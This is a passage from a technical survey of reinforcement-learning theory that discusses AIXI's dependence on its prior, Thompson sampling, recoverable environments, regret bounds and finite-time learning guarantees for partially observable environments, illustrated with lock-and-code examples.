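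Another solution is to shorten the agent's list of environments. If the list contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, it excludes the copies that punish disobedience forever, and no choice of positive weights can reintroduce them. Hutter's self-optimising theorem then applies to agents whose horizon grows without limit. But the agent has to be certain from the start that its world contains no traps, which is a lot to assume about an unknown environment. *From AGI to ASI* says more generally that shorter lists introduce additional strong assumptions, at least implicitly.

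One can also accept that optimality is relative to a prior. An agent that is 99 per cent confident that disobedience brings eternal punishment is right to obey, given its prior, and the low scores above arise only when its behaviour is evaluated under a different prior. This position is consistent, but it gives up on using AIXI to determine how much an agent should explore.

### What Hutter and his co-authors say now

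*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter wrote with Legg, Orseau and others, claims that AIXI is optimal only relative to the universal prior, a weaker claim than Hutter had expected in 2005. It still defends that prior as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary. It repeats the argument that any universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed overhead, but concedes that the choice of reference machine may cause problems in practice as well as in theory. The concession seems justified for an agent that has to act, since a fixed overhead of 7 bits is enough to make it dogmatic. As a remedy, the paper suggests training approximate universal predictors on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

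Others object to favouring simple environments at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify how they weight those environments. Choosing a better reference machine would not answer this objection.

Some papers still make the older claims. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising", although every policy is Pareto optimal and the self-optimising theorem does not cover AIXI's full list of environments. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence, but the reference machine is one of the remaining parameters.

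Meulemans and colleagues, again with Hutter as a co-author, also mention Pareto optimality and self-optimisation, and they call AIXI a theoretical gold standard because its list of environments is so general. But they say the conjecture that AIXI is strongly asymptotically optimal turned out to be false in general. Their main example is the dogmatic prior, and they add that some choices of reference machine make AIXI's standard simplicity prior dogmatic. To reduce the problem, they recommend giving AIXI another way to explore, such as Thompson sampling.

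## 2016: Thompson sampling, recoverable environments and regret

Thompson sampling, which Meulemans and colleagues recommend for AIXI, began as a rule for comparing medical treatments. In 2016 Leike and colleagues proved that a version of it learns to act well in any countable class of environments, including partially observable ones where no situation recurs. The algorithm has three lines:

1. Draw one environment at random, each with its posterior probability.
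2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, calculated with an ε that gradually falls to zero.
3. Go back to line 1.

In the room with 1,024 equally likely codes, a Bayes-optimal agent with discount 0.99 never leaves its chair. A Thompson sampling agent gets up at once, because in any environment it samples, entering the code that opens the door has value 0.90, compared with 0.5 for sitting. If the door stays shut, the agent rules out that code and samples another environment when the horizon ends. With a horizon of 459 steps, it needs about 235,000 steps on average to find the right code, assuming it tries only one code per horizon. Trying the codes one after another without waiting would take about 5,100 steps.

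The long commitment is wasteful here, but other environments require it. For the 22-step path that may open later, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the path being open. If it drew a new environment at every step and turned back whenever the path was closed in that environment, it would reach the end with a probability of about 10⁻²². Committing to one environment for a whole horizon raises this probability to 0.1.

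A dogmatic prior can only delay this agent. Suppose the prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on copies of the room where leaving the chair leads to hell. The agent still draws an ordinary room about once in a hundred periods, so it gets up after about 46,000 steps on average, and the first reward it earns afterwards rules out all the copies. But if one of the copies is the true environment, the agent walks into hell with probability one.

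### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already proposed Thompson sampling for general environments, under the name "Bayesian control rule". They assumed that a designer has built one expert agent for each possible environment, and looked for a single agent that stays as close as possible to the right expert without knowing which one that is. Their solution samples an expert from the posterior at every step and takes the action that this expert suggests.

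Much of their paper concerns how such an agent should treat its own actions. Suppose expert A has probability 0.2 and would press the left button, while expert B has probability 0.8 and would press the right one. The agent draws A at random and presses left. This press resulted from the agent's own draw, so it is no evidence about the lock. If the agent treated it as an observation, it would become certain that A is the right expert, because B would never have pressed left. Ortega and Braun therefore treat actions as causal interventions, which leave the probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8 until the next percept arrives.

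They proved that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert under assumptions they call mild. Leike and colleagues call two of these assumptions "arguably quite strong" and note that the proof also requires a finite class of environments. Their own proof requires only a countable class that contains the true environment.

### Why bad samples become rare

Leike explains the result by sorting the agent's possible draws into three groups of environments. The room example shows how the groups differ if the lock might be dead. With probability 0.9, no code works, and the 1,024 codes share the remaining 0.1. Suppose one of the codes does work.

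- **Good samples** have a best policy that also does well in the true environment. Here, only the environment with the right code qualifies.
- **Overestimates** predict at least as much reward as the true environment can give, but their best policies earn less. The environments with wrong codes belong here. When the agent draws one, it earns less than predicted and so learns that the environment is wrong.
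- **Underestimates** predict too little. If the agent draws the dead lock, it sits in the chair and receives exactly the predicted 0.5 per step, so it learns nothing. It discovers the error only when it draws a good sample and the door opens.

The agent discovers its overestimates by acting on them. The true environment keeps a positive posterior probability, so the agent also keeps drawing good samples, which eventually reveal its underestimates. But this can take a long time. In the door example, the agent draws the right code about once in 10,000 periods, so it needs 4.2 to 4.7 million steps on average to open the door.

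For deterministic environments, Leike considers this argument fairly easy to turn into a proof. When chance is involved, low rewards may just be bad luck, and it is hard to calculate how much the agent learns from a bad sample. The actual proof avoids this calculation:

1. The mixture's predictions become accurate for the policy that the agent follows, by on-policy convergence. Leike and colleagues extend this to the other candidates. They measure how far each candidate's predictions about the agent's own policy differ from the mixture's, and average these differences using the posterior probabilities. The expected average shrinks to zero.
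2. The posterior probabilities settle down. From some step on, a finite set of candidates holds almost all the probability, and each of them keeps at least some probability w.
3. Since the average difference is now tiny, candidates with almost all the probability make nearly the same predictions about the agent's own policy.
4. That policy is a random mixture of the candidates' best policies. The agent follows any particular one of them for the whole coming horizon with probability at least w². The square is there because a horizon can extend past the next draw, so the agent may have to draw the same candidate twice. With w = 0.1, two environments that differ by 0.5 about the results of one candidate's best policy must differ by at least 0.005 about the agent's own. So if they agree closely enough about the agent's policy, they also agree about each candidate's best policy.
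5. Let ρ be the environment that the agent draws. The best policy for the true environment has nearly the same value in ρ as in the true environment. The best policy for ρ has at least that value in ρ, and it too has nearly the same value in the true environment. So the agent is following a nearly optimal policy.

These steps hold with a probability that approaches 1. The gap between the best value and the agent's value never exceeds 1, so the expected gap shrinks to zero and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The proof gives no rate of convergence because w depends on what happens to the agent, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes.

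The Thompson sampling agent's posterior eventually concentrates on environments that the agent cannot distinguish from the true one under its own policy, so the agent may never learn which environment it is in. Unlike BayesExp, which learns the value of every policy, it explores only by following policies that are optimal in some candidate environment.

The theorem also places no condition on the discount, whereas BayesExp needs a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. However, BayesExp is weakly optimal, and optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) calls Thompson sampling weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues had left open whether it is.

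Because the theorem covers any countable class, it also applies when the environment contains other learning agents. If several Thompson sampling agents play an unknown game, and each agent's class includes the environment formed by the game and the other players, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves a result of this kind for computable games, and restates the algorithm so that the agent can choose each action without remembering which environment it last drew.

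### A gap that keeps returning

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, staying at the start gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The agent can instead step into a side room and then turn back or go one room further, but these moves give no reward. In the true environment, the further room only leads back to the start. In environment νₖ, an agent that goes there after step k finds a place that gives a reward of 1 forever.

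When the agent draws some νₖ whose path should be open, it enters the side room and continues, as the best policy for νₖ requires. In the true environment it should have turned back. From the side room, turning back has value γ/2, but going on has value at most γ²/2. The agent therefore falls short by at least

(γ − γ²)/2,

which is 0.045 at discount 0.9. A failed trip at step t rules out only the paths that should have opened by then, so the agent will later draw another νₖ and make the same mistake. With probability one this happens infinitely often, and the gap never gets any smaller.

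The trips become rarer. Suppose the prior gives 1/2 to the true environment and 1/(2k(k + 1)) to each νₖ. After a failed trip at step 100, the agent draws an environment with an open path at most once in 102 periods on average. Each period lasts at least 44 steps, so the agent waits an average of at least about 4,500 steps before the next trip.

An agent that drew a new environment in the side room would probably turn back. Leike and colleagues expected drawing at every step to give strong optimality under strong assumptions about the discount, but they considered it very inefficient in practice. In *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024) proved that the gap vanishes with probability one for an agent that draws at every step. The expected gap shrinks exponentially fast, and the agent identifies the true environment.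 But they assume a finite list of Markov decision processes that the agent can tell apart from its data. They also assume that every region of states remains accessible, so there are no traps.

### What the exploration costs

The bandit family that Leike used to defend the Bayes-optimal agent shows how much Thompson sampling can lose early on. One arm is known to give 0.99, and only one of the 100 others gives any reward. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and has a regret of 1 over 100 steps. The best policy in every candidate bandit is to pull one of the other arms, so a Thompson sampling agent never pulls the known arm, and its regret is about 50.

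Even this figure assumes that the agent draws a new environment after every failure. If it instead pulled each bad arm for a full horizon of 459 steps, it would lose about 99 in the first 100 steps.

But the prior can also make Thompson sampling behave almost like the Bayes-optimal agent. AIXI's list of environments contains its own mixture, whose posterior probability always equals its prior probability. If that probability is 0.99, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99 per cent of its periods and explores only in the rest. It is still asymptotically optimal, and its initial value is close to AIXI's. The theorem therefore does not determine how much reward the agent should give up early on to explore.

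Thompson sampling also leaves out one kind of exploration entirely. Suppose a note on the wall of the room gives the code, and reading it takes one step. A Bayes-optimal agent with discount 0.99 reads the note and opens the door, a plan with value 0.99¹¹ = 0.90. A Thompson sampling agent never reads the note, because the code is fixed in each environment that it might draw. The best policy for that environment goes straight to the buttons, and reading the note would waste a step.

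*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017), a shorter account by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, describes this as a possibly fundamental flaw of both Thompson sampling and optimism. It refers to work by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári on bandits whose arms have related rewards, where the most efficient exploration uses arms the agent already knows to be inferior. Leike and his colleagues think theorists had overlooked the problem because it doesn't occur in ordinary bandits or small Markov decision processes.

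### Recoverable environments

An agent caught in a trap counts as asymptotically optimal, although its regret grows linearly. To connect the two standards, Leike and colleagues needed a condition under which early mistakes stop mattering. They call an environment recoverable if

sup_π | E*[V*(hₜ)] − E_π[V*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here hₜ is the history at step t, and V*(hₜ) is the best value available from it. E* is the expectation when the agent has followed the best discounted policy up to step t, and E_π is the expectation when it has followed π instead. The supremum is over all policies, so even if an agent follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one, its expected value from then on must approach that of an agent that followed the best policy throughout, as t grows.

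Even the three rooms in a row from the R-max example are not recoverable under a constant discount. The third room gives 1 per step, and the agent needs two steps without reward to get there from the first. If the agent knows all this and the discount is 0.9, the best value is 1 in the third room and 0.9² = 0.81 in the first. An agent that has wasted its time in the first room is therefore 0.19 behind, whether at step 10 or step 1 million. In general, losing a reward of 1 for a single step always lowers the value by 1 − γ, so recovery would have to become faster and faster as the agent ages. Bandits are recoverable under a constant discount only because pulling an arm doesn't change the environment.

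If the horizon grows, the same detour costs less over time. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t the weight

e^(−√t)/√t.

The next two steps then hold about 1/√t of the remaining weight, so the detour loses the agent 0.1 at step 100 and 0.01 at step 10,000. With any growing horizon, every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable. A POMDP is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Ergodicity, which Hutter used for the Bayes-optimal agent, is a stronger condition because it must hold under every policy, while recoverability only requires that the agent can get back by following the best policy.

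The condition also excludes cases where the best discounted policy is too short-sighted, as in the room with the coded door at discount 0.9. An agent that stays in its chair there earns 0.5 less per step than one that has opened the door. With the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, an agent that knows the code sits for 60 steps before it starts pressing, and its regret stops growing at 30.

### From value to regret

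Leike and colleagues proved that if the true environment is recoverable, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The discount must meet three further conditions, each of which prevents a particular failure:

- Every step must have a positive weight. Otherwise the agent could act badly on the steps that don't count.
- The weights must never increase. If they went up and down, the agent could make its costly mistakes on the steps with low weight.
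- The effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise one exploration could take up a fixed fraction of the agent's life, again and again.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, and so do the weights e^(−√t)/√t. With ε = 0.01, the horizon for these weights grows from about 940 steps at step 10,000 to about 9,200 at step 1 million, but as a share of the agent's age it falls from 9 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

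The proof compares the agent with the policy that earns the most undiscounted reward over m steps. Because the environment is recoverable, the best value still available to the agent becomes almost as high, on average, as the best value available to that policy. The agent is optimal in mean, so its value approaches the best value available to it. Therefore, from some step t₀ on, that policy's expected discounted reward is at most ε above the agent's, whatever m is.

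It remains to get from discounted to undiscounted reward. A policy could be ahead on some steps and behind on others, but if its discounted lead stays below ε from every starting point after t₀, its total lead over m steps is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m. With t₀ = 10,000, ε = 0.01, m = 10 million and a discount of 0.99, the bound is about 110,000, or 0.011 per step. As m grows, the regret per step falls below any given level, because ε can be as small as one likes. But nobody knows t₀ in advance, so the theorem cannot say how many steps this takes, unlike the regret bounds for finite Markov decision processes.

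Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment on its list. Only the true environment has to be recoverable, whereas Hutter's theorem for the Bayes-optimal agent places a condition on the whole list. A Thompson sampling agent explores even if most environments on its list are traps, but exploring helps it only if the true environment isn't one of them.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives 0 and the other gives 1, and a policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret after a million steps is only 20. But each time it pulls the bad arm, however late, its value is at least 1 − γ below the best, which is 0.1 at discount 0.9. The policy is weakly optimal, and its regret is sublinear because its mistakes become rare, but it is not optimal in mean, which requires the expected loss in value to approach zero.

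### How much exploration is left to do

Both BayesExp and Thompson sampling explore enough in the long run, but neither gives a direct measure of how much exploration remains. *Exploration Potential* proposes one. For each candidate environment ν, take the value that ν's best policy has in ν, and compare it with the value that the agent's current model gives the same policy. The exploration potential after history h is the posterior average of these differences:

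EP(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · | V(π_ν, ν) − V̂(π_ν) |

Here π_ν is the best policy for ν, V(π_ν, ν) is its value in ν, and V̂(π_ν) is the agent's estimate, for example its value in the Bayesian mixture.

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a known option that gives 0.5 and an unknown one that always gives 1, with probability 0.05, or always gives 0. If the unknown option is good, the best policy is to pull it forever. This policy has a true value of 1 but a value of 0.05 under the mixture, a difference of 0.95. If the unknown option is bad, the best policy is to stay with the known one, which has a value of 0.5 in both cases, so the difference is 0. The exploration potential is therefore 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. One pull of the unknown option would reduce it to zero, but at discount 0.9 a Bayes-optimal agent never makes that pull, so the potential stays at 0.0475 forever.

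If an agent always follows the policy its model rates highest, its shortfall from the best value is at most the sum of two terms. The first is its error in predicting its own rewards, which vanishes by on-policy convergence. The second is the exploration potential divided by the posterior probability of the true environment. An agent can therefore become optimal by exploring so that the potential approaches zero, while gradually shifting to the policy its model rates highest. It can calculate the potential without knowing the true environment, although the result depends on its prior.

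The potential must also approach zero for any agent that is optimal in mean, but only if each environment has one clearly best policy. Suppose the unknown option gives 0.5 or 0 with equal probability. Staying with the known 0.5 is then optimal in both cases. But if the agent's calculation uses the unknown option as the best policy in the first case, the potential stays at 0.125, even though the agent has nothing useful to learn.

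Exploration potential and information gain lead to different behaviour in a bandit whose three arms have average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1 and the same amount of noise. Every arm is equally informative, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps pulling the third, while one that reduces exploration potential concentrates on the first two. Leike tested the second kind of agent on a bandit with four arms that paid off with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. After 10,000 steps it had less regret than a standard upper-confidence rule but more than Thompson sampling. He doesn't recommend this agent for more complex environments, and he left open whether his definition of exploration potential is the right one and how fast the potential should fall.

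### Leike's verdict

In his thesis, Leike compared eight notions of optimality. He rejected five of them because an agent that has to learn cannot be perfect from the start, every policy is Pareto optimal, and Bayes optimality and its equivalents depend on the prior.

The strictest of the remaining three requires a known step after which the agent's value stays within ε of the best possible with high probability. Leike thinks this is probably impossible for a class as large as all computable environments. Sublinear regret is impossible in general because of traps, but it is attainable in recoverable environments. Asymptotic optimality is therefore the only notion on the list that is objective, attainable and not trivial.

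Leike was not satisfied with asymptotic optimality. It ignores any finite number of steps, which fits badly with discounting, since a discounting agent cares most about the near future. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid traps, and even requires the agent to explore them in case they hide something valuable. Leike would have preferred guarantees for a finite number of steps, but he saw no way to get them without further assumptions about the environment. He ended the discussion without answering his main question of what a good optimality criterion for general reinforcement learning would be.

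## 2005 to 2026: guarantees in finite time for partially observable environments

Leike thought a finite-time guarantee would need further assumptions. Other researchers have looked for such assumptions, namely properties of an environment that limit how long learning takes. Most of their results concern POMDPs with finitely many hidden states.

### A lock without hints

Suppose a lock has A = 10 buttons and a code of H = 10 presses, so there are 10¹⁰ possible codes. The lock resets after every attempt, and the agent learns only whether the door has opened. Each failure rules out one code, so if all codes are equally likely, the chance of finding the right one within k attempts is at most k/10¹⁰. An agent needs five billion attempts for an even chance and ten billion in the worst case. Neither better exploration nor more computing power can reduce these numbers, because nothing the agent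 sees before its first success distinguishes the remaining codes.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses such a lock to prove a lower bound for learning in POMDPs. The agent sees one of two signals after each press. Each signal is as random as a coin toss except the last, which shows whether the whole code was right. The problem is then equivalent to a bandit with one arm for every code. The lock has only four hidden states, so even a very small POMDP can take exponentially long to learn.

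If a display showed after each press whether all presses so far were right, 91 attempts would always be enough to open the lock. The difference between 91 and ten billion comes entirely from what the agent can observe. Any general bound much smaller than Aᴴ therefore needs an assumption that excludes the lock without hints.

### Learning without resets

The agent restarts with every attempt at the lock. In 2005, Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour studied agents that act in a POMDP without ever being reset. They assumed that the agent can reach any hidden state from any other, which rules out traps.

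Their agent approximates a reset by acting in a way that gradually erases the effects of its past. In the room with two buttons and a ten-press code, suppose an agent has lost count of its presses. If it chooses at random between the chair and the two buttons for 100 steps, and the door stays shut, the number of presses in the lock's current group is about equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. Each probability is within 0.3 percentage points of 10 per cent, whatever the number was at the start. The agent can then test short policies one after another under nearly the same conditions and compare their rewards.

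The bound for this method doesn't depend on the number of hidden states, but it grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Jin and colleagues note that no algorithm can avoid this growth without further restrictions. For a lock without hints, the horizon is at least the length of the code, so the bound allows enough time to try every code.

### Observations that reveal the hidden state

Suppose the lock with ten buttons also has a lamp. After each press, the lamp lights with probability 0.55 if all presses so far have been right and 0.45 otherwise. An agent that knows this can find the code one press at a time. It enters the presses it already knows, tries each button many times in the next position, and keeps the button that lights the lamp most often.

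| How often the lamp is right | α | Attempts that suffice for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 9.5 billion |
| 55 per cent | 0.1 | 152,000 |
| 60 per cent | 0.2 | 38,000 |
| always | 1 | 91 |

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) gives a general measure, α, of how much the observations reveal about the hidden state. At each step, the observation probabilities form a matrix with one column for each hidden state. A POMDP is α-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least α at every step. This value is above zero exactly when any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common produce different observation probabilities, though a single observation may still give very little information about the hidden state.

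Jin and colleagues had used the same condition to give the first proof that an algorithm can efficiently learn a broad class of POMDPs in which exploration is essential. If the lamp lights after the third press in 52 per cent of attempts under some policy, the first three presses must have been right in 70 per cent of attempts, since 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. If the measured frequency is off by one percentage point, the estimate of 70 per cent is off by ten points, because the calculation divides by α, which is 0.1 here.

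An agent that doesn't know how reliable the lamp is can't do this calculation directly. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the environment with matrices that convert the probabilities of present observations into those of future ones, without referring to hidden states. Their algorithm estimates the matrices from groups of three consecutive observations, then follows the best policy for the most favourable model that fits the data. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs a number of attempts proportional to 1/ε² times a polynomial in H, A, 1/α, the number of hidden states S and the number of observations O.

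The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is simpler:

1. Keep every α-weakly revealing model that gives the data so far a probability close to the highest that any model gives them.
2. Among these models, find the one that promises the most reward, and follow its best policy for one attempt.
3. Add the results to the data and return to line 1.

This applies the optimism of UCRL2 to hidden states. After K attempts, the regret is at most √K times a polynomial in the same quantities, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can make the regret grow more slowly with K.

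The dependence on 1/α is also unavoidable. For every α below 1/2, Liu and colleagues constructed an α-weakly revealing POMDP in which any algorithm needs on the order of 1/(αH) attempts, or Aᴴ⁻¹ if that is smaller, to find a policy within 1/2 of the best.

One observation cannot reveal the hidden state in this sense if there are more hidden states than possible observations, so Liu and colleagues assume instead that m observations in a row reveal it. Suppose the lamp is always right but works only after the fifth and tenth presses. The agent can search for the first half of the code and then for the second, which takes at most 200,000 attempts. Their algorithm follows an optimistic policy up to some step and then acts at random to learn which hidden state it had reached. Its bound grows with a power of Aᵐ, and some POMDPs require on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ attempts. For the lock without hints,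 m has to cover the whole attempt, so the number of attempts needed is exponential again.

These bounds limit the number of attempts, not the computing time. Even when the model is known, finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that a naive version of their optimistic step takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO. For the lock with the lamp, this exponent is 440, which gives about 10¹⁹¹ operations, ignoring constants.

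When actions have deterministic effects on the hidden state, as in the lock, Jin and colleagues can also keep computing time low. Both the number of samples and the number of operations are then at most on the order of

H²SA · log(HSA/p) / (min{ε/(H√O), ξ})²,

where p is the allowed probability of failure and ξ is the smallest distance between the observation probabilities of two hidden states. Here it is enough to tell individual states apart, so the environment may have more hidden states than observations.

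### When a short memory is enough

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, reduced the computing time for random effects as well. Their condition, observability, requires that for any two distributions b and b′ over hidden states,

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ κ‖b − b′‖₁,

where O is the matrix of observation probabilities, κ is a positive constant, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. For the lamp that is right 55 per cent of the time, κ is 0.1, the same as α. In general the two constants differ by at most a factor that depends on the numbers of states and observations.

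In an observable POMDP, old information becomes less useful for estimating the current hidden state. Suppose one observer knows everything that has happened, while another arrives late and at first considers all hidden states equally likely. If both then see the same actions and observations, their beliefs move closer together on average and nearly agree after L steps, where L grows only with logarithms of the problem's size and a power of 1/κ. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) uses this to plan in a known POMDP by treating the last L actions and observations as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process, which loses very little reward.

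If the POMDP is unknown, the agent has to explore states that it never sees. Golowich and colleagues show how to do this without optimism. The agent can estimate the probability of each observation at a given step under a given policy. It looks for O policies, where O is the number of possible observations, such that every other policy's observation probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −2 and 2. In an observable POMDP, the same weights also relate the probabilities of the hidden states. So if any policy reaches some hidden state with probability q, a random choice among the O policies reaches it with probability at least q/(4O²). If the agent only observes whether a lamp is on or off, O is 2 and this bound is q/16.

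This holds in the agent's estimated model, which may be wrong about states the agent has rarely visited. The algorithm therefore alternates between building a model and choosing new policies from it. In each round, either the model is good enough or the new policies reach a hidden state that the agent had rarely visited. The second case can happen at most once for each combination of state and step, by an argument similar to the pigeonhole argument for E3.

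The number of samples and the computing time are both at most (OA)^(CL), where C is a constant and L is the smaller of

ln(HSO/(εκ))/κ⁴ and ln²(HSO/(εκ))/κ².

This bound is quasipolynomial, because the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For long tasks it grows far more slowly than an exponential bound, but it is still huge. For a ten-press code, a lamp that is right 75 per cent of the time and ε = 0.1, L is about 107 steps, more than ten times the length of the code, so the agent would have to remember the entire attempt. Trying every code would take much less time than the bound allows. Golowich and colleagues left open whether a quasipolynomial-time algorithm could learn from only polynomially many samples.

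They argued that their result was close to the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), two papers refuted this hypothesis in October 2026, so the proof of the lower bound now has a false premise. The refutation doesn't make planning any faster. The same paper calculates that the kind of algorithm it studies can beat older 3-SAT algorithms only on problems with more than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that the Satisfiability Hypothesis remains plausible. A lower bound for POMDPs would need a new proof based on an assumption of this kind.

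### Planning is not learning

The most recent advance, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), replaces observability with a weaker condition for planning in a known POMDP. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if there is a rule for guessing the hidden state from a single observation that is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is.

Over a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, at least one guess is probably right, and a planner that knew which one could calculate its beliefs exactly from that step on. The planner never learns which guesses were right, so it keeps a short record of recent events, together with the probabilities that the last correct guess was one step ago, two steps ago and so on. The method works even in POMDPs where the distant past continues to matter. Its computing time is quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ, with an exponent of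 order ln(H/ε)/ρ. A computer can find the best ρ for a given POMDP in polynomial time, whereas finding the best κ is NP-hard.

But decodability cannot replace the revealing conditions when the agent has to learn. In the lock without hints, the hidden state at each step is either "all correct so far" or "not all correct". A coin toss identifies each state with probability 1/2, so the lock is 1/2-decodable even though its observations reveal nothing. Planning is easy because an agent that knows the model knows the code, but learning still takes up to ten billion attempts.

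### Predictions instead of hidden states

In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations, which describe an agent's situation by the probabilities that certain tests will succeed. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, for example "if I press 4, 7 and 1, the door opens". If 4, 7 and 1 are the last three digits of the code, this test succeeds with probability 1 when the first seven presses were right and 0 otherwise. Its probability can therefore replace the hidden state. A finite list of tests is enough to describe an environment if their probabilities determine those of all other tests.

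*GEC* (2022) puts m-step weakly revealing POMDPs in this form. Its list of tests contains every sequence of m observations with m − 1 actions between them. With ten buttons, two possible observations and m = 3, the list has 800 tests. The paper measures how hard an environment is to explore by comparing an agent's errors about the next policy it tries with its errors on data it already has. The agent learns quickly if it can't keep making large errors about new policies while fitting its old data well.

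Predictive states cover more environments than POMDPs with finitely many hidden states, but they don't make the lock without hints any easier. An agent that doesn't know the last three presses can't tell which of the 1,000 possible three-press tests is the useful one.

### Choosing a summary of the history

An agent might also have several candidate summaries of its history. A summary is a rule, such as "keep the last two observations", that maps every history to one of finitely many states. In 2011, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, Rémi Munos and Daniil Ryabko studied an agent that has a list of summaries and knows only that at least one of them makes the environment Markovian. Their algorithm tries each summary by running a method like UCRL2 as if that summary were correct. It then uses the summary with the highest reward that the data can guarantee.

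They compared this agent with one that knows the right summary and its best policy. The regret after T steps is on the order of T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. In 2013, Phuong Nguyen and colleagues extended the result to infinite lists and removed a term that could grow exponentially with the diameter. In the same year, the group found an algorithm for finite lists with regret on the order of √T, or 1,000 in this example, which is the best possible rate even when the right summary is known.

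For the lock without hints, one correct summary is the sequence of presses entered so far in the current attempt, which has about 1.1 billion states. The agent could instead consider a separate summary for each code, recording only the number of presses made so far and whether they all match that code. Each of these summaries has about 20 states, but there are ten billion summaries. The exponential growth is now in the number of states or the length of the list of summaries, rather than in the number of attempts.

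Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou (2021) prove a guarantee that holds in every environment, even if the agent's summary of its history is incorrect. Their agent runs an optimistic learning rule on whatever summary it has. The time it takes to approach its final performance depends on the number of states in the summary and on how long it takes to evaluate a good policy, but not on the complexity of the environment. However, the agent incurs a permanent loss proportional to the summary's distortion, which measures how much the values of actions can differ between histories that the summary treats as the same. For example, an agent that remembers only whether the door is open can't distinguish nine right presses from nine wrong ones, so the distortion is large and the guarantee is weak.

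### When the agent cannot see its reward

All these agents see every reward they receive. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which optimism fails because the agent does not. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin just to its left and a large coin at the far right. It receives the reward for any coin it collects, but sees the amount only if it has first pushed a button, which subtracts some reward. If the agent is patient enough, the best policy is to go straight to the large coin without pushing the button.

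An optimistic agent first assumes that both coins are worth the maximum, so it takes the nearer one, which is the small coin. Since it doesn't see the amount, it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it takes the same coin every time. It never pushes the button, because even in its most favourable model doing so only reduces its reward. R-max and UCRL2 rely on observing worse outcomes than expected to correct their optimistic estimates, and the agent never observes one here.

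A simpler version shows what the agent misses. Suppose one coin is worth 1 and the other 0.1, either is equally likely to be the better one, and the agent can take one coin per step. For a single payment of 1 it can see what it receives from then on. If it never pays, it earns 0.55 per step on average. If it pays, it earns 0.55 on the first coin and then 1 on every later one. Over n steps, paying is worthwhile when

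0.45(n − 1) > 1,

which is true for n = 4 or more. A Bayes-optimal agent with at least four steps left therefore pays. A Thompson sampling agent never does, for the same reason that it never reads the note with the door code.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from estimates of reward. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, including actions such as pushing the button. If the smallest count is too low compared with the logarithm of the number of steps so far, the agent goes to the state with that count and takes the corresponding action. Otherwise it follows the policy that looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores whenever the smallest count is below the logarithm, so it takes even the rarest action about 14 times in the first million steps.

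They proved that this agent's policy converges to the best one if the agent can reach every state from every other and can observe each reward under some circumstances. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes. In 2025, Kazemipour, Parisi and others proved a finite bound for a different algorithm. Both results are for finite environments whose states the agent can see, so neither covers environments where the state and the reward are both hidden.

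### Environments outside every assumption

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 monograph is about finite environments whose state the agent can see, and it has no chapter on partial observability.

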